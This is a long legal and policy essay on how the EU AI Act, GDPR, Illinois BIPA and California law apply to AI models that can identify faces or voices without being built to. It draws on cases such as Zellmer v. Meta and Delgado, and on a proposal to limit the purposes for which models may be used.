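PimEyes, a face search engine, is an obvious target of the ban. Anyone can upload a photograph of a face, and the service returns similar faces from across the web, with links to the pages where they appear. According to Köver (2026), *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, PimEyes measures features such as the distances between eyes, nose and mouth and compares them with records of billions of other faces. A subscription for up to 75 searches a day costs €32.90 a month in Germany. *Prohibited practices*, a web page by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German agency that supervises AI, gives a very similar example of banned conduct, an AI tool that indiscriminately takes faces from social media to create a database of several billion images.

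PimEyes was still online in October 2026. Germany had made the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for enforcing the ban only that summer, well over a year after it took effect. The agency told Köver that it had received one complaint, but it would not comment on current or planned proceedings, so it may already be investigating. PimEyes might also have a partial defence. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25* (2025) notes that databases from before the ban are exempt unless their owners later expand them by untargeted scraping with AI, though a search engine that keeps up with the web would presumably have done so.

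Data protection authorities were able to act against Clearview AI without the new ban. Italy and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30 million in 2024. The Italian authority found a breach of purpose limitation, among other violations.

The silence about PimEyes isn't evidence for or against foreseeability as a trigger, because a face search engine would be covered under any of the tests, whether intent, foresight, capability or use. It does suggest that a captioning model would be a low priority for enforcement. A year after the prohibitions took effect, an earlier article in the Future of Privacy Forum's series found no announced enforcement action under any of them and described the responsible authorities as scattered across and within the member states.

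### What the captioning company would write and do

The company's product is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. A purpose statement that follows CNIL's advice might read:

> The purpose is to develop a vision-language model that describes photographs, reads out signs and labels, and answers questions about the contents of pictures. The model may also become able to judge whether two pictures show the same person, name well-known people, estimate age and mood, and work out where a picture was taken. The company does not seek these abilities. The service returns only text, never the numerical lists that a customer could use to build an index of faces.

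The first sentence gives the type of system and the capabilities the company wants. The next covers the risky capabilities it can foresee, and the last describes an exclusion by design. Accepting only one picture at a time would not count as such an exclusion, because a customer could still compare two people by pasting their photographs side by side into one image. A promise in the terms of service not to match faces would not count either.

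The company must tell people about this purpose when it collects the photographs. The opening sentence gives the company no reason to keep people's names in the captions. After testing, the company can revise the list of abilities to match what it found.

The draft high-risk guidelines require the company's materials to be consistent at release, so the manual, contracts and brochure should all exclude identifying people. A customer story on the company's website about a shop that uses the model to recognise banned visitors would undo the exclusion, and advertising that the model works "on any picture, for any job" would weaken it. If the company advertises captions that convey how people feel, the model may be classed as high-risk because of emotion recognition.

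The guidelines on prohibited practices add duties that the company can't meet with documents alone. Paragraph 40, which Inside Privacy quotes, makes providers responsible for not marketing general-purpose systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, lists what the Commission expects of providers: technical safeguards and user controls, clear exclusions in the terms, instructions on oversight, continued monitoring of the system, and action when they learn of misuse. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* points out that some of the prohibitions can apply whatever the provider intended or knew, so providers should assess what their systems are likely to be able to do in practice.

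For example, an employer might send the captioning service a picture of its office every hour and ask which staff look unhappy. The Act bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical and safety uses. If the model runs on the captioning company's servers and the company notices the pattern, the Commission would expect it to step in, although it need not monitor everything its customers do. If the company has published the model's parameters, it will not see such requests, but it can still forbid them in the licence and train the model to refuse them. The Future of Privacy Forum says the guidelines divide responsibility according to who is best placed to prevent the harm, which in that case would often be the employer.

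### Long lists and disclaimers

Critics of the foreseeability view can object that a long list of capabilities is no longer a purpose. A company should be able to use a purpose to decide which data to leave out and whether a later use is new. CNIL's object detector passes this test because detecting pedestrians doesn't require knowing their names. The language model does poorly because its list of capabilities excludes hardly any text. All three statements that CNIL accepts are also open-ended, since they end in "etc."

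A list can even loosen the rules. If the captioning company's purpose includes judging whether two pictures show the same person, clear, named portraits start to look necessary. If the company later decided to sell face matching, it could say this had been its purpose from the start. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to list everything.

The objection succeeds against a single undivided list, which is all CNIL requires. It is much weaker if the developer separates the abilities it seeks from those it merely expects, as the captioning company's statement does, and judges necessity and compatibility only by the abilities it seeks. The expected abilities then serve as a warning to the people in the photographs. The AI Act also discourages padding the list, because a company that lists face identification as foreseeable in its GDPR documents has given the authorities evidence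 under paragraph 12 and will need to exclude that use clearly everywhere else.

Another objection is that a company can escape the rules by writing a disclaimer. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, "merely asserting" an exclusion is insufficient if the provider's overall presentation promotes the excluded use, so a provider that sells its system to recruiters cannot escape by forbidding recruitment in the small print. But if every document rules out face identification, paragraph 12 gives no reason to class the captioning model as high-risk, even though the company knows the model still matches faces just as well.

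Such a disclaimer costs some companies more than others. DLA Piper observes that many general-purpose providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, and they could exclude high-risk uses only by giving up some customers in those areas. Paragraph 12 therefore has most effect on companies that profit from high-risk uses. A company with no such customers can write the disclaimer in a few careful sentences, and its obligations concerning the ability itself then come mainly from the guidelines on prohibited practices and from data protection law.

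The captioning company may lose more from the exclusion than it expects, because blind users have good reason to want to know which of their friends are in a picture. If the company adds that function for them, identifying people becomes part of the product's intended purpose, whatever the terms say about shops.

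## The view that rules should attach to what a system can do

A disclaimer does not make the captioning model any worse at matching faces. On the capability view, that ability should decide the company's duties, whatever the company intended, foresaw or wrote in its manual. The argument has four steps:

1. The ability to identify people is what puts them at risk. A thief who steals a file of face measurements can use it to recognise the people in it, whether the owner compiled it to catch criminals or to fit hats.
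2. Outsiders can test an ability, but a company can disguise its intent. Anyone with access to the captioning model can show it pairs of photographs and count the right answers.
3. Nobody can replace a face after someone has misused a record of it, so a law that waits for misuse comes too late.
4. The duties should therefore begin as soon as the ability exists.

This is more convincing for stored records than for models, because a stolen file already lists the people it endangers. The captioning model contains no such list and can expose a stranger only when someone supplies her photograph and something to compare it with.

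### What the Illinois law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, protects "biometric identifiers", which it defines by much the same list as Texas, including voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Before a private company obtains someone's identifier, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, for what specific purpose and for how long, and receive a written release. It must publish a schedule for destroying identifiers once they have served their initial purpose or within three years of its last dealings with the person, whichever comes first. It may not sell them. BIPA applies regardless of the company's purpose, though that purpose affects what the company must disclose and when it must destroy the identifiers.

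Anyone aggrieved by a violation can sue. A successful plaintiff can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater. In its findings, the legislature reasoned that people can change a stolen social security number but have "no recourse" once someone compromises their biometrics.

BIPA is not a pure capability rule, because its damages clause awards fixed sums only if the company was at least negligent. A company that could not have discovered, even with care, that its data identified people has not been negligent. Under the clause's wording, it might face an injunction and legal costs but not the fixed sums.

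The list of identifiers does not require that a scan be able to identify anyone. Read literally, it would cover a party app that maps guests' faces to draw rabbit ears on them, and the app's maker would need every guest's signature. Courts have avoided this result by relying on the ordinary meaning of "identifier", under which a scan counts only if it could identify a person.

### Zellmer v. Meta

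Judge Nelson (2024) set out this reading in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. He drew on *Hazlitt v. Apple*, a 2020 case in which the plaintiffs alleged that Apple's Photos app scanned the faces in users' pictures and let users attach names to them in an album called People. Apple replied that it did not use the scans to identify anyone. A federal court in southern Illinois rejected that defence because BIPA covers scans that could identify people, even if the company never uses them that way. A higher court later vacated the judgment on other grounds, but Nelson found the Illinois court's reasoning "particularly persuasive".

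The reading makes BIPA stricter than Article 9(1) of the GDPR, which depends on purpose. A hat shop in Chicago that measured its customers' faces precisely enough to single them out would need a written release from each of them, even if it never used the measurements to recognize anyone.

Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature, launched in 2010, proposed names for the people in a user's pictures. The software cropped each face it found, centred and scaled the crop, and converted it into a string of numbers called a "face signature". It then compared the signature with stored "face templates" of users who had switched on face recognition and were connected to the person uploading the picture. Facebook deleted the signature immediately, whether or not it found a match.

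The trial judge had thought it unreasonable to require consent from every stranger in a photograph. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" identifiers and Illinois courts apply a statute's clear wording even when the results are harsh.

Zellmer lost anyway, because the court concluded that face signatures could not identify him. A Facebook product manager had stated that the numbers contain no information about facial features or the distances between them, that nobody can reverse-engineer them, and that non-users remain anonymous to Facebook. Zellmer answered that a signature could predict a person's age and gender. The court replied that knowing someone's gender only halves the number of people it could be, and noted that Facebook's software had wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman.

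Nelson writes that face signatures cannot identify "a person", which is a broader claim than the opinion's evidence supports. Tag Suggestions existed to put names to faces, and it did so by comparing signatures with templates. Facebook had no template of Zellmer, but if it had made one, the same signature might well have been enough to name him. Facebook did make templates of its users, and in 2021 it agreed to pay $650 million to settle a class action by Illinois consumers, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

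Other courts may not follow the Ninth Circuit. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, observes that the Ninth Circuit is not ordinarily the leading authority on an Illinois statute, and that the appeals courts could split.

### Voice recordings and photo albums

Natalie Delgado, a Facebook user in Illinois, dictated messages, sent voice recordings and made calls through Messenger. She claims that Meta obtained her voiceprint without the notice and release that BIPA requires. Meta says it had only recordings and never used them to identify her.

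Judge Susan Illston, who is hearing the case in California, has treated ability as the test from the start. In February 2024, according to Courthouse News, she held that plaintiffs need only allege that the data made Meta "capable of determining their identities". Meta later tried to limit its evidence to technology that it had "set up" for the voices of Illinois users. The Northern District of California's *Order re: Discovery Dispute* (2025) overruled that objection, so Meta also had to answer questions about what its technology could do. This supports the claim that outsiders can test abilities, since a plaintiff can obtain evidence about systems that only the company can inspect, but it also shows that such proof can take years.

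In May 2026 Illston refused to decide the case for Meta without a trial. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that she unsealed the decision in June. According to *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a commentary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, she repeated the test from *Zellmer*: "BIPA applies if it could." Delgado had produced evidence that Meta links recordings to accounts and has systems for probabilistic matching. Illston also held that a voiceprint can exist even if the speaker never enrolled by formally submitting a voice sample under her name. Whether Meta could identify Delgado remains in dispute.

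A voiceprint claim against Meta under California law failed in September 2026. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he opened his account. That kind of consent is harder to use as a defence in Illinois, where the company must specifically describe its collection of biometric data and obtain a release for it.

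A case about Siri, Apple's voice assistant, comes closer to an unintended ability. Siri analyses speech to work out which words the user said. Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026) explains that the court let users sue as a group after they plausibly alleged that this analysis turns every utterance into "feature vectors", lists of numbers that can identify the speaker. If the plaintiffs prove this, Apple could be liable for a by-product of software it built to understand words.

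Apple also faces a possible trial over its Photos app. *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans* (Holland, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal judge in East St. Louis, Illinois, largely rejected the company's attempt to avoid one. The decision lets the claims proceed but does not establish that Apple broke the law. If the app works as the *Hazlitt* plaintiffs described, Apple will find it hard to rely on *Zellmer*, because an album that groups faces under names provides the reference that Facebook lacked for Zellmer.

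### NameTag and the image generators

In September 2026, two parents and their children in Illinois and California sued Meta over its use of photographs, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. No court has yet tested their claims.

Part of the suit concerns NameTag, an unreleased face recognition feature for Meta's smart glasses. *Загрузили фото в соцсеть* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that researchers found NameTag's components that summer in the Meta AI app, which users had installed more than 50 million times. Three models located a face in the camera's view, cropped it and converted it into a biometric template, which the app could compare with templates on the wearer's phone. Meta removed the components after the researchers published their findings.

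The plaintiffs allege that Meta made biometric templates from photographs on Facebook and Instagram. The allegation covers photographs of people who use neither service, according to the identity-verification company Sumsub (2026). But the plaintiffs concede that Meta has not disclosed whether it used the Facebook and Instagram photographs for NameTag. In a statement quoted in InternetUA's *Фото мільйонів людей в Instagram могли використати в Meta* (2026), Meta calls the suit baseless and says that it has shipped nothing to consumers and has made no final decision about the feature.

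The suit also covers Emu and Muse Image, two Meta models that generate pictures. The plaintiffs say that training on photographs of people could create and store mathematical representations of individual facial features, and that these are biometric identifiers. Meta trained the original Emu on 1.1 billion image-text pairs but, as Antipov points out, the size of a training set does not prove that training produced such representations.

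The legal question is whether training that encodes facial features creates a biometric identifier. If the plaintiffs can prove their facts, the answer for NameTag is fairly clearly yes, because a template made to recognise a person's face can identify that person.

For the image generators, the plaintiffs might point to the numbers a model computes from each photograph during training, which resemble Facebook's face signatures. But these numbers exist only briefly, and *Zellmer* left open whether a company "collects" something it deletes almost at once. The company also couldn't identify anyone from them without something to compare them with.

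The finished parameters last much longer, but they contain no separate record of each face. The plaintiffs would have a better argument if a generator could produce a recognisable picture of a private person from her name alone, since the parameters would then hold enough information about her face to identify her. But a court would still have to accept that parameters shaped by a billion pictures are a "scan" of one woman's face.

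The court may never reach the question. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* describes Meta's November 2026 motion to dismiss. Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their particular photographs, and that BIPA exempts it because it has a financial services subsidiary. BIPA exempts financial institutions subject to a federal financial privacy law, along with their affiliates. If the exemption argument succeeds, other technology companies with a payments business will probably try it too.

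### California's definition of personal information

California applies a capability test to AI systems. The California Privacy Protection Agency notes that, since 1 January 2025, the state's definition of personal information has included AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A trained system can therefore count as personal information, and people's rights over their data may extend to it. However, the agency chose intent as the test for which training needs a risk assessment.

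The definition fits a language model that can recite a private person's home address, but it fits the captioning model less well. When the captioning model reports that two photographs show the same woman, it reveals something about her, but the user supplied both pictures.

The word "systems" may also matter. If a filter reliably blocks home addresses, the operator can argue that the system cannot output them, although the model inside it could. A company that publishes the model's parameters without the filter cannot make that argument.

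### Breadth, thresholds and harm

If most models trained on captioned pictures can match faces, a capability rule covers most such models, including one that a museum uses only to catalogue landscapes. BIPA is narrower because it excludes photographs and regulates the identifiers a company obtains, not software that could produce them. The museum has obtained nobody's face geometry, so it has no duties under BIPA. California's definition gives such users less protection because it covers the system itself.

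BIPA's duty is also much harder to meet than California's risk assessment requirement, since no company can collect written releases from everyone in a billion web photographs. The Ninth Circuit was inconsistent about this burden. It declined to read non-users out of BIPA just because Meta could not practically ask them for consent. Later in the same opinion, it supported its reading of "identifier" by noting that Meta would not have to abandon key services.

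A legislature could deal with the burden more directly by requiring only testing and disclosure when a model has the ability, and requiring consent when someone uses that ability on people. This division makes more sense for models than BIPA's single requirement of a release, because models endanger people mainly through use.

It is also unclear how reliable an identification must be. Illston declined to say when a recording becomes a voiceprint, and Barnes & Thornburg advise employers to comply when in doubt. Reliability depends on the number of candidates as well as the model's accuracy. Suppose a model wrongly declares a match for one in a thousand pairs of different people. If a shop compares an innocent visitor with 20 banned customers, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. If someone compares the same visitor with a million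 faces, the model will return about a thousand false matches. The model is therefore useful to the shop but nearly useless for identifying strangers among a million faces. A workable threshold would have to specify both an error rate and a number of candidates, and BIPA specifies neither.

Businesses can also owe large sums when nobody has lost anything. A company that negligently took the identifiers of a million people would owe $1 billion, at $1,000 per person, even if no one had misused them. In August 2024, Illinois limited this exposure by making it a single violation to repeatedly take the same identifier from the same person by the same method, so an employee who has clocked in with a fingerprint 500 times can recover only once.

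Federal courts require a concrete injury, but the Ninth Circuit has held that creating a face template without consent is one. That is reasonable for templates, because thieves can steal them and the people they identify cannot change them. It would be much harder to defend for a model that could match faces but that nobody has used to do so.

### Data, model or whole system

In June 2026 Meta sought permission for an immediate appeal in Delgado's case. MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) summarises the question as whether a recording counts as a voiceprint simply because a company could convert it into different data that, combined with still other data, could identify the speaker. Illston refused permission in July. MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) reports her view that *Zellmer* had already supplied the legal standard.

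Meta's question is a good one, and *Zellmer* does not fully answer it. To decide whether data "can identify" someone, a court must make assumptions about what software and records are available for the task. The Ninth Circuit considered the face signature largely by itself, while Illston considered the recordings together with Meta's account records and matching systems. Without a limit on which tools count, any firm with voicemail would hold voiceprints, because it could download speaker recognition software. The GDPR raises a similar problem, since applying it requires deciding which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used.

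One sensible limit would be to count only the tools and records the company already has. That would explain both results, since Facebook had no template of Zellmer, while Delgado has evidence that Meta had everything it needed. A company could then gain or lose the ability without changing its model, by acquiring or deleting a list of names.

### The captioning model in Illinois

A pure capability rule would treat Alder and Birch the same, because their captioning models are identical. Alder would have no reason to avoid testing for face matching, and Birch would gain nothing from not knowing what its model could do. This is the view's clearest advantage over a rule based on intent. But the duties would begin as soon as the model became good enough at comparing faces, which would happen unnoticed during training, so either company could be in breach before it could find out.

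BIPA would apply more selectively. It does not cover collecting the photographs. If the captioning company removes the names from the captions and discards the numbers that the model computes from each picture, its position resembles Facebook's in *Zellmer*. If it keeps the names and the numbers, a plaintiff could argue that the company can identify the same people by name in new pictures.

If the company keeps a file of those numbers to find duplicates, it faces more legal risk under BIPA than under the EU's ban on scraped face databases, because under BIPA an innocent purpose is no defence if the file could identify people.

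After release, a blind customer photographs a friend. If the company's server describes the picture and keeps nothing, *Zellmer* again favours the company. If the company adds a function that names the customer's friends, it must store a record of each friend's face. Each friend must first consent in writing, and the customer cannot consent for them.

The shop that checks visitors against photographs of banned customers has the model, the visitors' faces and the list. If these together can identify people, the shop needs a written release from every visitor before scanning them, including the people it has banned. BIPA has no exemption for preventing crime, as Texas law does, so the shop could hardly run such a system lawfully. If the model runs on the captioning company's servers, a visitor might sue that company as well, even if its terms forbid face matching, because its servers would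 still have scanned her face.

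## The view that rules should follow a trained model into each later use

A legislature could also regulate the captioning model only when someone puts it to a new use. The company would have no obligations for an ability that nobody uses, and the shop that uses the model on its visitors would have to justify doing so. The Texas clause on reuse works roughly this way for stored face measurements. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier propose a similar limit for the model itself, which they call purpose limitation for models.

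### From the clinic to the insurer

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's main example is a research group at a public university hospital. Psychiatric patients volunteer their medical records and recordings of their speech because they want to improve diagnosis, and the group trains a model that detects depression and anxiety disorders from a person's voice. An insurer then buys the model and runs it on calls to its hotline to work out which applicants are bad risks. Their project page adds a second buyer, a company that builds systems to evaluate job interviews.

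The GDPR's purpose limitation loses its hold in three steps:

1. While the group holds the recordings, they are personal data, and the group may use them only for its stated purpose or a compatible one.
2. The finished model consists of parameters. If nobody can recover the patients' data from them, they are anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies, and the group can sell the model to anyone.
3. When the insurer runs the model, the result is personal data again. But it describes an applicant who never took part in the study, so the purpose the patients agreed to doesn't limit what the insurer does with it.

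The group could also sell the anonymised recordings to the insurer, which could train its own model on them. It is doubtful that a voice recording can be anonymised, but other health data could be passed on and used in the same way. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite UK Biobank, a store of volunteers' medical data, which shared anonymised data sets with insurance companies.

The applicant has rights in the third step, because the insurer needs a legal ground for processing her health data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier expect the insurer to rely on her consent, which she can hardly refuse if refusing ends her application. Under the GDPR, consent counts only if it is freely given, so a regulator could reject hers. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's complaint is therefore partly about enforcement. Violations are hard to prove, the damage in a single case is often minor, and few people go to court. The insurer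 can also feed the predicted illness into a larger risk model that never displays it, so the applicant may not learn that anyone assessed her mental health.

### What a developer would have to settle before training

The proposal has two rules. The first allows people to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. The second requires anyone who trains a model on a data set to be able to prove why the data was originally collected, and to keep the training and the model's use within that purpose. The first rule would stop the insurer from using the hospital's model, and the second would stop it from training its own on the hospital's recordings. Both rules cover anonymous data and still apply when the model or the data passes to a new owner.

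Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier are inconsistent about how closely the purposes must match. Their definitions require the same purpose, but elsewhere they accept a compatible one. The difference would matter to a second hospital wanting to use the depression model to decide which callers to an emergency line need help first. They also criticise the GDPR's compatibility test because its criteria are vague and companies apply it to themselves. A compatibility test for models would have the same weakness unless a supervisor applied it.

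Before training, the developer would state the model's purpose and trace the data to their origin to check that they suit it. The developer would also assess the risks of other uses, including unintended ones. If the assessment found a high-risk use, such as one on the AI Act's list, the developer would have to register the model with a central authority, which would keep a public database. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest the European Commission's AI Office as supervisor and the EU's planned database of high-risk systems as the register. The office would check that later uses fit the registered purpose. *Updating purpose limitation for AI* leaves the criteria for registration to future work.

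These preliminary duties don't depend on later use. The risk assessment depends on what a developer can foresee, and registration depends on what the model makes possible. Birch, which never tested its captioning model for face matching, would have to consider that ability before training began. Nearly every general-purpose model would have to be registered, because nearly all of them can rank job applicants.

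### Power over people outside the data

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue partly from trust. Patients who donate recordings to medical research don't expect to help an insurer turn people away, and fewer will donate if that happens. Researchers also have exemptions under the GDPR because their work benefits the public, and those exemptions lose their justification if the resulting model is moved from research to commercial use.

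Their other argument is that the potential to use a model is itself a form of power, which the holder has before using it on anybody. Whoever holds the depression model can estimate the mental health of anyone whose voice they can record. Individual rights don't limit this power, because they only let people object to particular uses. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want the law to prevent the risk in advance, with stricter rules where a model could affect more people or more important interests.

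The argument from power supports their two rules less well than the argument from trust does. Suppose the insurer pays a thousand people to record their voices and describe their medical history, and tells them it will use the data to screen applicants. The model it trains is equally good and serves exactly the purpose it disclosed, but applicants are no safer than before. Protecting them requires a rule about screening itself, whatever data the insurer trained on.

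### Later stages in UK and EU law

Regulators already divide a model's development and use into stages. In its 2024 consultation *Generative AI second call for evidence*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, distinguished three purposes: compiling a store of scraped data, developing a model, and developing an application based on that model. The captioning company would have to document each purpose separately, even if it did all the work itself. If it reused the photographs to train a second model, it would have to consider what the people in them could reasonably have expected when the processing began.

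Funta and Kohlenz divide the stages differently, treating training, validation and application as distinct stages, each of which may change the purpose. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, complained that the ICO had not made clear what it meant by terms such as fine-tuning and data curation. These meanings matter in practice because a company that fine-tunes someone else's model needs to know whether it has started a new purpose or continued an old one.

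UK law has since become more detailed about reuse. According to *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm RPC, an organisation that collected data on the basis of consent cannot simply argue that a new purpose is compatible. It generally has to ask for consent again, with a few exceptions, such as combating crime when asking again would be unreasonable. A British hospital that relied on consent would have to ask its patients again before giving an insurer their recordings, but it could still sell an anonymous model without asking them.

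Whether a model is anonymous therefore matters, and the EDPB, the board on which the EU's national data protection authorities sit, addresses the question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It considers a model anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, whether by extracting the data from the parameters or by querying the model. A model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice cannot meet this test. Other models may, but the developer has to support the claim with documents and tests, and authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use.

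If a model is not anonymous, a company that deploys someone else's model must check whether the developer trained it on unlawfully processed data. The company should consider where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement, and it should check more thoroughly when its own use creates more risk for the people whose data is in the training set. A provider's declaration under the AI Act that a system complies with data protection law is not conclusive. Authorities can also act against the developer and, in some cases, order it to erase the model.

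The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running an anonymous model, even if the training was unlawful. The deployer then has GDPR duties only for the new personal data it collects and processes.

The opinion narrows the gap that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe, because developers can no longer assume that a finished model falls outside the GDPR. But it protects the people in the training set, and the depression model could reveal nothing about those patients and still diagnose strangers. A captioning model that only compares two pictures supplied by the user might also count as anonymous, whereas one that names people from their faces probably would not. The EDPB also expressly left out the compatibility of purposes, which is Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's main concern.

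The AI Act gives the applicant more protection. Article 25(1)(c) covers anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system already on the market or in service, including a general-purpose system, in a way that makes it high-risk. That party becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties, such as risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. Assessing risk for health insurance is a high-risk use, and so is the shop's face matching. The original provider must normally supply the new one with information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk changes. The captioning company's disclaimer would thus leave the shop with all the duties but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them, which for a small shop may amount to a ban.

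An insurer with a compliance department can do the paperwork and use a model for a new purpose, because Article 25 does not require the new purpose to fit the old one. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that the provider of a high-risk system must be open about the original purpose of its data but may pursue a different one.

### A new purpose with every question

In the hospital example, the developer intended the ability, and only the insurer's use of it is in dispute. The first of Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rules also covers an ability that nobody intended, as long as the model has a narrow purpose. If the captioning company gathered its photographs to describe pictures for blind people, the shop may not use the model to match faces, whether or not the company ever discovered that it could. Nobody has to predict the ability, test for it or decide how accurate it must be before the law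 applies.

A general-purpose model has no narrow purpose to depart from. The ICO warns developers against very broad purposes and expects purposes to become easier to specify closer to deployment. This holds for an application that answers customers' emails, but not for the general-purpose application that the ICO also gives as an example. That application can do everything the ICO's other examples do, and its purpose is as broad at the end of development as at the start.

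A chat service is an application of this kind. In one afternoon a user might upload a holiday photograph and ask for a caption, ask where it was taken, ask whether a man in the background appears in another picture, and then paste in six CVs for ranking. The purpose changes each time, but nobody sells or transfers a model or signs a new contract, so a supervisor who watches for transfers would have nothing to examine.

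It is also hard to say who should be responsible for these changes. An employer who regularly ranks applicants this way may have changed the service's purpose under Article 25 of the AI Act, but the Act defines intended purpose by the provider's documents, and the employer has written none. A private person who tries to identify a stranger may fall outside both the AI Act and the GDPR. In its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, on who controls the data at each stage, the ICO accepts that accountability may be harder to allocate for generative AI than in simpler contexts.

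The operator of the service is the easiest party to supervise, since it receives every question. But it cannot easily tell one purpose from another. A nurse who is worried about a patient and an insurer who wants a reason to reject him could upload the same recording and type the same words. To tell them apart, the operator would have to identify its users and record what they do, so a rule meant to protect personal data would require the operator to collect more of it. The operator could instead refuse such requests from everyone, but then the nurse would get no answer either, and the rule would no longer depend on purpose.

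### Published models

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, people can run the model on their own computers, and the developer can no longer see even the questions they ask it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would still allow publication, but the developer would have to state the model's purpose beforehand, and everyone who used, altered or republished the model would have to keep to that purpose. If the risk assessment had found a high-risk use, the developer would need the authority's permission to publish. The authority could instead require "hosted access", under which the developer keeps the parameters and lets selected users send requests that fit the stated purpose.

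A stated purpose would have some effect on a hospital or an insurer, which has auditors and a reputation to lose, but little effect on someone who downloads the model anonymously. The authority's decision would matter much more, but the authority has to make it before there is any later use to judge, so it can only consider what the model can do and what people are likely to do with it. For open-weight models, supervision of later use therefore depends in practice on a judgement about capability at release.

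Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also argue that the AI Act encourages publication by exempting many open-weight models. Their example is Mixtral 8x7B, which the French start-up Mistral released in December 2023, around the time the negotiators announced the exemption. The timing is weak evidence, since Mistral had already published a model openly that September. The final Act also does not exempt systems that someone puts on the market or into service as high-risk, so the insurer would gain nothing by starting from a free copy.

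### A buyer that rejects the limits

A seller can restrict later uses by contract, without new legislation. The AI company Anthropic forbids customers to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for building autonomous weapons. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), the US Defense Department approached the company in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on an internal platform, and asked it to replace these restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused. The department maintained that it, not a private company, should decide what its AI tools may do.

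A federal court in California noted in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that everyone agreed the department could buy from a less restrictive supplier. The government went further in February and March 2026, when President Trump and Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court ruled against the government in August.

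On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found that the limits built into Claude and the unsettled contract were enough to support the department's doubts about relying on the model in military work. Judge Henderson dissented, reasoning that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a risk for which the government may blacklist a supplier. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case.

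A contractual limit lasts only as long as the buyer accepts it, and a seller that insists on one may suffer heavy losses. A statutory limit like the one Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose would not depend on the seller's willingness to lose a customer. But they suggest enforcing it through the institutions of the AI Act, and the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

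## Does face recognition arise without being trained for?

In 2021 the AI company OpenAI published CLIP, a model it had trained to match 400 million web pictures with their accompanying text. OpenAI did not train CLIP to recognize faces, but its developers tested whether it could. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the test, which used photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures. CLIP computed a list of numbers for each photograph and each candidate name, and the developers took the name whose numbers were closest to the photograph's as CLIP's answer.

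The best version of CLIP chose the right name for a face 59.2% of the time when given 100 names, compared with 1% for guessing. Its accuracy was 43.3% with 1,000 names and 42.2% with 2,000. The developers had supplied no labelled faces for the task, so CLIP could only have learned the names from the web pictures it was trained on.

*Towards Identity-Aware Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2024) suggests that CLIP probably uses the ethnic associations of some names to help match them with faces. But this shortcut can't explain much of the 2021 result. Even if it narrowed 2,000 names to 50, guessing among those would be right only 2% of the time.

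Radford and colleagues did not think CLIP would appeal to people who wanted face recognition, because better tools already existed. They also predicted that more powerful models would need fewer pictures of a person to connect the face with the name.

### True matches and false matches

Naming someone requires a list of names. Face verification requires only two images, and most of the later experiments test it. The usual method is to compare the numbers that a model computes for each picture and declare a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Two rates describe the result:

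- The **true match rate** is the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts as matches.
- The **false match rate** is the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly accepts.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a true match rate means little without the false match rate at which it was measured. A system that guessed at random would have equal rates, so at a false match rate of 1% it would find 1% of the true matches.

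### Image encoders without extra training

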